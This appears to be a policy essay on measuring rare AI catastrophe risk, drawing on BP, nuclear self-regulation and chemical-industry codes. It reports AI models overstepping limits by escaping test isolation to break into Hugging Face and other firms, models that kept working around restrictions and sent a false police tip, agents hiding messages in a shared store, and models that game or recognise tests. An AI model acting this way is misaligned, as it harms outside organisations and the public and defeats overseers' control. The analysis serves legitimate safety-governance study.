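A shared cause present in only 1% of attempts makes a catastrophe almost eleven times as likely, and a third of testers would miss it. A hundred trials will almost certainly reveal safeguards that always fail together, but only if the trials include whatever makes the safeguards fail. Testers who haven't thought of the attacker's trick could get results like those in the first row, however dangerous the system is. They can look for shared causes directly, for example by taking every method that beats one safeguard and trying it on the other two.

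### BP's low injury rates

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers starting up a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. In 2004 the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, well below the industry average. Three workers died there that year, but the rate counted each death the same as any other injury.

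Most workplace injuries come from falls, vehicles and dropped objects. Handrails and better boots prevent some of them but do not stop a tower from overflowing, so a lower injury rate did not mean a lower risk of explosion. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP's executives had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that the refineries' processes were safe.

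BP could have used better proxies. The federal Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable material eight times before, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. BP had not investigated these events.

Five years later, on April 20, 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. They congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work. That night gas from the well exploded and killed eleven people. Transocean's executives still received bonuses based partly on injury statistics, and the company described 2010 as its best year for safety.

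An AI developer could make BP's mistake by treating a fall in complaints about offensive answers as evidence that its models are unlikely to help cause a pandemic.

### Near misses as warnings and as reassurance

A near miss is an event in which some safeguards failed but serious harm did not follow. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) explains why organisations with little experience of disaster should study such events. What happened is only one of many things that could have happened, so an organisation can learn from disasters it narrowly avoided and from ones it only imagines. Airlines, for example, have far more near-collisions than collisions, so near-collisions give them much more to learn from. An organisation can also study each event in more detail and from several points of view.

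March and his colleagues noted that a near-collision is hard to interpret, because it may mean that flying is more dangerous than it looked or that pilots and controllers can be relied on to prevent a crash.

A calculation with the three safeguards helps decide between these readings. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether the developer has good safeguards, which each fail 10% of the time, or bad ones, which each fail 50% of the time. On one attempt, two safeguards fail and the third holds. If the observer knows only that there was no catastrophe, they should multiply the odds that the safeguards are good by 1.14. If they know what happened to each safeguard, they should instead divide those odds by about 14. The near miss is therefore strong evidence that the safeguards are bad, even though the absence of a catastrophe, taken alone, slightly favours good ones.

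Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of an imaginary unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or survived only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

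Dillon and Tinsley then asked people operating an imaginary Mars rover to decide whether to drive on in conditions that might damage it. Participants who had learned of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often, because the risk felt smaller. After considering whether these participants were just learning sensibly from past successes, the researchers concluded that the near misses had lowered people's sense of danger without necessarily improving their knowledge of it.

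These were hypothetical decisions with no lives or careers at stake, so they don't show how a developer's safety team would behave. The effect also depends on how people describe the event. In later experiments about hurricanes, published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became less cautious after near misses that looked like disasters that did not happen, but more cautious after near misses that looked like disasters that almost happened. The wording of a developer's incident report may therefore affect what the company's managers learn from it.

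### Capability tests and the biology trial

Developers rely mainly on capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology, frontier models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting by 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models could also help beginners do physical laboratory work.

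The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and involved 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a type not known to cause disease. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants got a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some of them unnecessary, but no instructions.

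Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate.

The AI group did make better progress. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

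The trial is a better proxy for pandemic risk than a written test because it measures something much closer to what an attacker would have to do. Most beginners still failed with help from models that had beaten experts on written tests, partly because the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Anyone relying on the written tests alone would probably have overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a novice.

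But those models are now out of date, and the trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish. If a regulator wanted this proxy to track changes in the risk, it would have to repeat the trial for each new generation of models. It would also want to test people with some training, since they may be more likely to attempt an attack and better able to spot a model's mistakes. Even a perfect trial would not measure the number of attackers.

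Tests also lose value when people have a stake in the results. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. If training rewards good test results, an AI model may learn to get them without becoming safer, even if nobody programs it to. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

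A developer can keep a test out of training, so Gasser and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they write that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation. But the developer may fail to keep it out. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included parts of several standard tests in GPT-4's training data.

A developer gains from a low score on tests for dangerous capabilities, and the easiest way to get one is to test badly, for instance by giving the model too little time or the wrong tools. Outside testers are therefore most useful when they have as much time and access as the developer's own staff.

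Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures instead of a single score, giving every test an expiry date, and regularly checking whether each test still measures what it should. They compare the problem to the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror passed inspection before launch despite being the wrong shape. The instrument used to check the mirror was faulty, and NASA had no effective independent cross-check.

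One suggested warning sign is a gap between test scores and real-world outcomes. Officials can't check for that gap with catastrophes, but they can compare a cheap test with a more realistic and expensive one, as the biology trial did.

### What the break-ins of 2026 measured

Real events have provided a check on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could hack, and OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first disclosure that the abilities measured in tests also work in real settings. Break-ins like this are also closer to a loss of control than any test score, since the models acted against real organisations without being told to.

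OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how three protections that could have stopped the models all fell short: isolation from the internet, training to behave well, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. The models escaped through previously unknown software flaws. Training had rewarded some of them for cheating. The monitors were not running on these evaluations, although OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

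The incident happened partly because the models lacked protections that OpenAI's customers' models have. OpenAI had left them out because it was testing what the models could do. When it later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what the public version of ChatGPT would do, but a better guide to the danger from models that a developer tests or uses in-house with fewer safeguards.

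There were earlier warnings. Agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) began leaving each other messages in a shared software store on May 12, and one reached the internet on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI's security team removed exposed passwords, blocked one route of attack and rebuilt the system. On July 8, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuilding, agents got back onto the internet. Within four days they had broken into Hugging Face.

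This resembles BP's failure to investigate the releases from its vent system, but OpenAI's managers were not simply reassured by a near miss, as participants were in the rover experiments. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Somebody had observed the proxy, which was on the causal path to the break-in, but the information did not reach the people who decided to resume testing.

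### How the search affects the count

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) includes the number of cases the company examined, which most incident reports omit. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins at three organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. That rate is almost 5,000 times as high as in Anthropic's own review. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because AISI counted a wider range of actions and had deliberately given the model internet access. But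 the difference shows that an incident rate can depend much more on test conditions than on which developer's model is more dangerous.

The count also depends on how hard a developer looks. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January 2026, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider later search, of about 481 million records, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The victims would have been little help in checking the first search, because the two organisations Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

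If one developer has 100 near misses and finds 60, and another has 200 and finds 20, the safer developer reports three times as many. A high count is therefore reasonably good evidence that a developer's safeguards often fail, but a low count may mean only that the developer didn't look very hard.

Freedman and Hadfield's point that the public depends on voluntary disclosure seems right in Anthropic's case. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The public would have known about that attack without OpenAI's admission, though perhaps not whose models were behind it.

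Adding up incidents across the industry can also mislead, because incidents at different companies may share a cause. Meta, which disclosed a break-in on August 5, had used the same testing contractor as Anthropic, a company called Irregular. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular called Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Meta was the third developer to report a failure, but treating its incident and Anthropic's as independent evidence would count the same mistake twice.

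The contractor's mistake also removed the barrier around Anthropic's models and weakened any reluctance they might have had to attack a real target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so when the mistake connected them to real companies, they often assumed that the companies were part of the exercise. A tester who had measured the two safeguards separately and multiplied their failure rates would have underestimated the risk.

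The companies drew different lessons. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real, while an older one had carried on. Anthropic acknowledged that three incidents on different tasks were not a controlled comparison. The evidence that a barrier had failed unnoticed for months was much stronger than the evidence that newer models behave better, though Anthropic's optimism may prove correct.

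### Smaller incidents and a false police tip

Much smaller incidents could be a useful proxy for catastrophes because they happen more often. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around download limits, and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact.

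On July 18, for example, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them, though more than eleven weeks had passed since the tip.

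A false tip is far less serious than a catastrophe, but it may be more relevant to one than a worker's fall was to the explosion at Texas City. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI also listed persistence among the causes of the Hugging Face break-in. If the same tendency leads to both minor and serious incidents, the minor ones could give early warning, but nobody has yet shown that the rates of the two rise and fall together. Anthropic could test this by tracking both across several generations of models.

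Developers can also count failures that harmed nobody. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched recent internal tests and found various mistakes in how it had set up its isolated environments. Models had exploited some of these mistakes but had not compromised any outside system. These are near misses in the strict sense, and Anthropic found them only because it looked. An eleven-week delay would matter more for these than for the police tip, because another developer might be making the same mistake in the meantime.

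### What developers have to report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the laws that require incident reports and finds that most of the definitions are based on harm that has already happened.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
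| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

Only the last item in California's definition can be met without anyone having been harmed. It doesn't cover deception in a test designed to make the model deceptive. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, so the change lets the state learn about at least some dangers in advance.

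These laws would probably have missed much of what happened in 2026. Nobody died or was injured in the break-ins at Hugging Face and the other companies. Anthropic's models were mostly mistaken about where they were, and there is little sign that they were deceiving Anthropic, so California's exception doesn't seem to fit. OpenAI's case is harder because its models got around their controls in a test of hacking rather than deception, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether this involved deception and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The false police tip and the mistakes that Anthropic found in its isolated environments seem to fall outside both laws.

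A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) shows what information officials lacked. Two days after Meta disclosed its incident, the senator asked the company to say within a month when it had first detected the attack, when it had told the victim, whether it had informed any federal agency, and whether there had been earlier incidents that it had not disclosed. A law that covered near misses could have made Meta supply this information without being asked.

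Public databases only partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of "near harm", but it depends on news stories and submissions from the public, who can't see a developer's internal tests. Sidhu and colleagues note that well-established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also point out that automatic monitoring is not enough. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people reported 38% of the incidents. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making near misses easy to report and protecting the employees who raise them. These measures might have helped OpenAI's early warnings reach the right people.

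A duty to report near misses would be harder to write than a duty to report deaths. Officials would have to decide how many safeguards must fail before an event counts, and whether repeated failures are one incident or several. Anthropic's six runs are three incidents if counted by victim, but one if counted by cause. A definition that covered every blocked attempt could produce more reports than officials could handle. A definition that relied on the company's own judgment of catastrophic risk would let it leave out the cases it least wanted to report.

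A duty to report near misses could also discourage developers from looking for them, as Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning suggests. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report their unintentional violations. An AI regulator could similarly be lenient about near misses that a developer finds and reports, and harsh about those it hides. To make developers' counts comparable, the regulator could require them all to search the same kinds of records by the same method, and to report how many records they searched and what they found.

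## How self-regulation has fared in other industries with rare disasters

Industries with rare disasters have tried voluntary schemes, legal duties and mixtures of the two, in some cases for more than forty years. The industries differed in whether outsiders could see the harm, whether anyone could see good proxies for it, and who could punish a firm that did badly. American nuclear power is the best-known success of self-regulation, but a powerful regulator backed it.

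### Inspection by fellow operators

In March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A presidential commission wanted strict standards from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and told the industry to set and police its own as well. That December, though no law required it, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the change in how the industry then ran its plants as extraordinary.

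In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described its inspections. A team of about 20 people visited each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on its report. It also watched the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to think of safety as ticking boxes.

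INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant that the site had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

INPO can compare plants without waiting for meltdowns because it has good proxies. Members send it data on failed components, unplanned shutdowns and other events, which it turns into indicators. American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) gives the example of Oconee, a station whose staff can compare its three reactors with one another, while head office compares the company's plants with the whole industry. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports that it has monitored such data continuously since 2014 and steps in when a plant's performance starts to decline. Many of the indicators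 track events that can lead to a meltdown, such as the failure of a backup generator.

### Peers, an insurer and a regulator

INPO keeps its grades from the public, so customers and voters can't act on them, but other chief executives can. Once a year, INPO's president gathered them in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and the others might offer to lend staff. At dinner afterwards, INPO named only the plants with a 1, a grade one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

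The grades also affect what plants pay for insurance. Utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and charges less for sites with good grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried. In 2010 the insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies. Members now authorise INPO to give the insurer copies of the full evaluation reports.

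The NRC does not normally see the grades, but INPO tells it about serious problems. If INPO finds that a plant has broken federal rules, it asks the company to report the violation and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the company fails to report it.

From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but was not satisfied with the response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company then submitted a restart plan, which an industry panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs.

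INPO had pressed the company for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, so peer pressure alone had failed. But the NRC's order alone might not have changed the company's leadership either. Rees compares the NRC to a gorilla in the closet, which makes utilities take INPO seriously even when it stays out of sight. INPO did sometimes succeed without a federal order. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that during INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

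### Why one plant's accident threatens the others

Rees's title refers to the industry's belief that an accident at any plant could ruin every company. The 2011 Fukushima accident showed that this fear was reasonable, since it led Germany to close its reactors and ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States.

The American Price-Anderson Act also requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's liability insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who scorns the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation. Each owner's contribution is now capped at roughly $160 million per reactor, but in 1979 the cap was $5 million, a small sum for a company with a nuclear plant. INPO's founders probably had more to fear from voters and politicians who might close their plants.

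Defenders of self-regulation expect AI developers to be careful because an accident at one company could ruin them all. Nuclear companies had the same motive, but it was not enough by itself. They also let rivals' staff inspect their plants, so each company could find out whether the others were endangering it.

### Who deserves the credit for safer plants

The United States has not had another meltdown at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island. American reactors had run for about 450 reactor-years before that accident and have run for roughly 4,600 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would have had about a 9% chance of falling in the first 450. The record therefore suggests that plants became safer, but it does not come close to proving it, even after more than four decades with about a hundred reactors.

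The proxy measures of safety are more convincing. The National Commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. The median nuclear plant now produces more than 93% of the electricity it could, and workers' collective radiation dose is near its record low.

Even good proxies can miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years despite inspections by both INPO and the NRC. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant postpone the inspection that revealed the hole, largely to save the owner money. INPO began special reviews of this kind of leak in 2003.

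It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every plant both joined it and came under the NRC, which tightened its own rules after 1979. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO along with the utilities' own culture, a strong independent regulator and the NRC's focus on the most important risks.

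Safety was also profitable for nuclear plants. INPO's Jeff Place says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A plant that avoids such shutdowns is probably safer, and it also sells more electricity. Much of INPO's work fell under what Coglianese and Lazer call scenario A, in which firms gain from both making plans and carrying them out.

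Coal ash shows how utilities behaved when there was less outside pressure behind self-regulation. Utilities that had opposed regulation of this toxic waste offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants overseen by INPO and the NRC. The comparison is rough, since an ash spill is much less frightening than a meltdown and does not threaten the whole industry. But it counts against the idea that utilities were simply unusually responsible companies.

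INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening. According to Camacho, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though some of the others said they might join later. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has justified plans for fewer federal inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Cutting inspections is risky if that culture depends partly on the NRC. Wolak and Taylor warn that changes in the electricity industry's structure have created new conflicts between safety and companies' finances. When INPO began, most utilities were regional monopolies that could pass approved costs on to their customers.

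### A chemical industry code without inspectors

After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies also feared that one company's accident could ruin them all. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries the public considered untrustworthy or unsafe. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made one such code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

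King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's program. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the company had to check it. A board member of the industry's trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

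King and Lenox examined whether peer pressure and shared values could make such a scheme work, or whether, as they feared, it would act as a "smoke screen" for careless companies. Using federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, they compared members with non-members across about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and for each facility's size and line of business. Members polluted more than similar non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the programme started.

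Lenox told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. An industry representative replied that the association had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Neil Gunningham had already examined the scheme's weaknesses in *Policing Pollution* (1994) and recommended against leaving the industry to run it alone.

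Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) came to a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and accounted for firms choosing whether to join. Member firms' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to statistically similar plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership was associated with losing about four years of progress.

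The same researchers got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same period. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

| Study | Plants | Years | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | About 3,600 | 1987–1996 | Slower improvement in toxic emissions |
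| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, on pollution | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, on accidents | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | 69% fewer accidents |

These results don't fit well with a simple theory that self-regulation works when outsiders can see the outcome. Members did worse on emissions, which anyone could look up for each plant in the federal data, and better on accidents, which are rarer and give outsiders less information about any one plant.

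A likely explanation is that accidents harm the company more than pollution does. An explosion can destroy equipment, kill staff and stop production, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. The law may also have helped, because from 1992 federal rules required plants with dangerous chemicals to manage the risk of accidents. Responsible Care's process safety code may have helped members comply with those rules, while its pollution code had less legal backing.

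The accident study is probably the best evidence for defenders of AI self-regulation, because it suggests that a scheme with no inspectors and hardly any sanctions can prevent accidents. But its estimate implies that members would have had more than four accidents a year per 100 plants without the scheme. Most of these must have been far smaller than Bhopal, and such accidents were common enough for companies to learn from them. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) warns that large accidents mostly have different causes from the ones occupational safety programmes target, as BP's low injury rates showed. Chemical leaks and fires are better proxies for a disaster than workers' falls, but nobody has shown that Responsible Care made another Bhopal 69% less likely.

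Investors treated the programme as if it worked. According to the Tuck School of Business, King found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies' share prices much less than before. This disturbed him because his other research had found no improvement in members' performance. The later accident study suggests that investors may have had better reason for confidence than he thought, although they could not have known it at the time.

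### Laws that require firms to manage risks

Legal duties to manage risk have a better record, though the evidence has gaps. Coglianese and Lazer report that after American meat and poultry plants had to adopt hazard plans, Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

Compliance, however, was poor. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and 42 plants had not fully analysed their hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. Seafood inspectors had even less information, because they visited each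 processor about once a year, and about half the time the product line they had come to see was not running.

The regulators thus had the same weakness that critics expect in AI inspectors, yet the food apparently got safer. Even an incomplete plan may have led plants to fix obvious problems. But the department also set limits for Salmonella and tested the meat, so the tests may have caused some of the improvement credited to the plans.

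Coglianese and Lazer warn that these figures compare the years before and after a rule without controlling for other causes. This problem is worse for chemical accidents. The chemical industry's damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the worker-safety rule dates from 1992 and the EPA's rule to protect the public from 1996. The decline may have begun before either rule existed, and Responsible Care started during the same decade.

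Massachusetts claimed that its law deserved some of the credit for a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and for an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But other New England states also did better than the national average on emissions, even though they had no comparable law.

Lori Bennear made the missing comparison in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in states that required firms to plan for less pollution and others in states that did not. Plants under a planning law reduced their toxic releases by about 30% more and were more likely to change their production methods to create less waste. But the effect lasted only about six years. Firms may have run out of easy improvements, or the plans may have become routine paperwork, as Coglianese fears would happen to AI firms' plans.

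A planning law like the one in Massachusetts, which did not require firms to follow their plans, therefore seems to have worked better on pollution than Responsible Care did. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Bennear counted pounds of chemicals while Gamper-Rabindran and Finger weighted them by toxicity. The planning laws also had an advantage that an AI law might lack, since firms that look for waste often find ways to save money.

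### When firms keep their promises

Legal pressure also affects whether firms keep voluntary promises. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had told the EPA they would police themselves. These facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors. Facilities that had promised without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through, while those with a history of poor compliance were less likely to.

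The findings about surveillance and threats can be reconciled. A company that promises only to escape punishment may lose interest once the threat passes, while a company that means its promise still benefits from knowing that somebody will check on it and its rivals. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of firms' good intentions but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their findings also imply that a government should not rely on promises from the worst-performing companies, which are the ones it most needs to change.

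Developers' early safety promises met only one of these two conditions. The developers made them voluntarily, which is encouraging, but nobody was monitoring them closely. Because many of the promises were about preparing for dangers that had not yet appeared, regulators also had little history to help them identify the developers least likely to keep them.

### What a few fast-changing developers could copy

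The industries compare with frontier AI as follows.

| Case | Could outsiders see the harm? | Who saw good proxies? | Who could punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes, but meltdowns were too rare to compare plants | INPO, the insurer and the NRC | Peers, the insurer and above all the NRC |
| Responsible Care | Emissions and ordinary accidents, yes; disasters were too rare | The public, for emissions | The association in theory; regulators where a law applied |
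| Meat and poultry | Illness, yes; the plant responsible, rarely | Government inspectors, through Salmonella tests | The Department of Agriculture |
| Pollution planning laws | Yes, through public emissions data | The public and state agencies | State agencies, mainly for failing to plan |
| Frontier AI | No catastrophe has happened | Mainly developers, with a few invited evaluators | EU and Californian officials, and New York's from 2027 |

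Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are fewer frontier developers than the 26 utilities INPO oversaw in 2011, and they can easily afford an inspectorate. INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million and attracts experts by matching the industry's salaries. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases somewhat similar to AI, including physicists' efforts in 1939 and the 1975 Asilomar conference. Such efforts seemed more likely when the field was small, the risks were salient and the government looked ready to intervene. Governments usually intervened afterwards.

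INPO's knowledge of what good operation looks like would be the hardest thing to copy for AI. Its inspectors compare reactors of a few designs that have run for decades, and engineers broadly understand how a core melts. Everyone agrees that it is bad if a plant's backup generators keep failing. AI evaluators have no such settled indicators, and by the time they had established which ones mattered, developers might have replaced the models. INPO needed about nine years, until the Peach Bottom affair, to establish its authority.

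Competition is another obstacle. A utility in Pennsylvania lost nothing when an engineer from Georgia saw how it ran a reactor, but AI developers guard their methods from rivals. The National Commission expected the same difficulty in offshore drilling, where companies guard their technology and fear antitrust claims. Using permanent inspectors who are barred for some time from returning to a rival would reduce the problem, but they would lose touch with the newest methods.

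AI developers could also leave a body like INPO more easily than nuclear operators can leave INPO. A nuclear operator needs a federal licence and insurance, and it cannot move its plant. California, New York and the EU do not require AI developers to insure against a catastrophe, so no insurer can insist on inspections as the nuclear insurer does. Reactor start-ups have been reluctant to join INPO even though they need a licence, which suggests that new AI developers would be reluctant to join an AI equivalent.

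An industry inspectorate would also have to stay out of politics. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists its exclusive focus on safety among the reasons for its success. The National Commission said the oil industry's safety body should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. Oil companies nevertheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety within that institute in 2011.

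A single developer could copy the US Navy's submarine safety programme without its rivals' help. The Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years between 1915 and 1963. It created the programme, SUBSAFE, after the *Thresher* sank in 1963, and by 2011 it had not lost a submarine certified under it. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule could choose only from designs that a separate technical authority had approved, and a third office enforced the safety rules. A developer could similarly prevent the executives who want a release from deciding which tests a model must pass. But the Navy could see whether SUBSAFE worked, because at the old rate it would have lost about 16 submarines between 1963 and 2011. A developer's record might be clean both before and after it set up a safety office, so it could not tell from that record whether the office worked.

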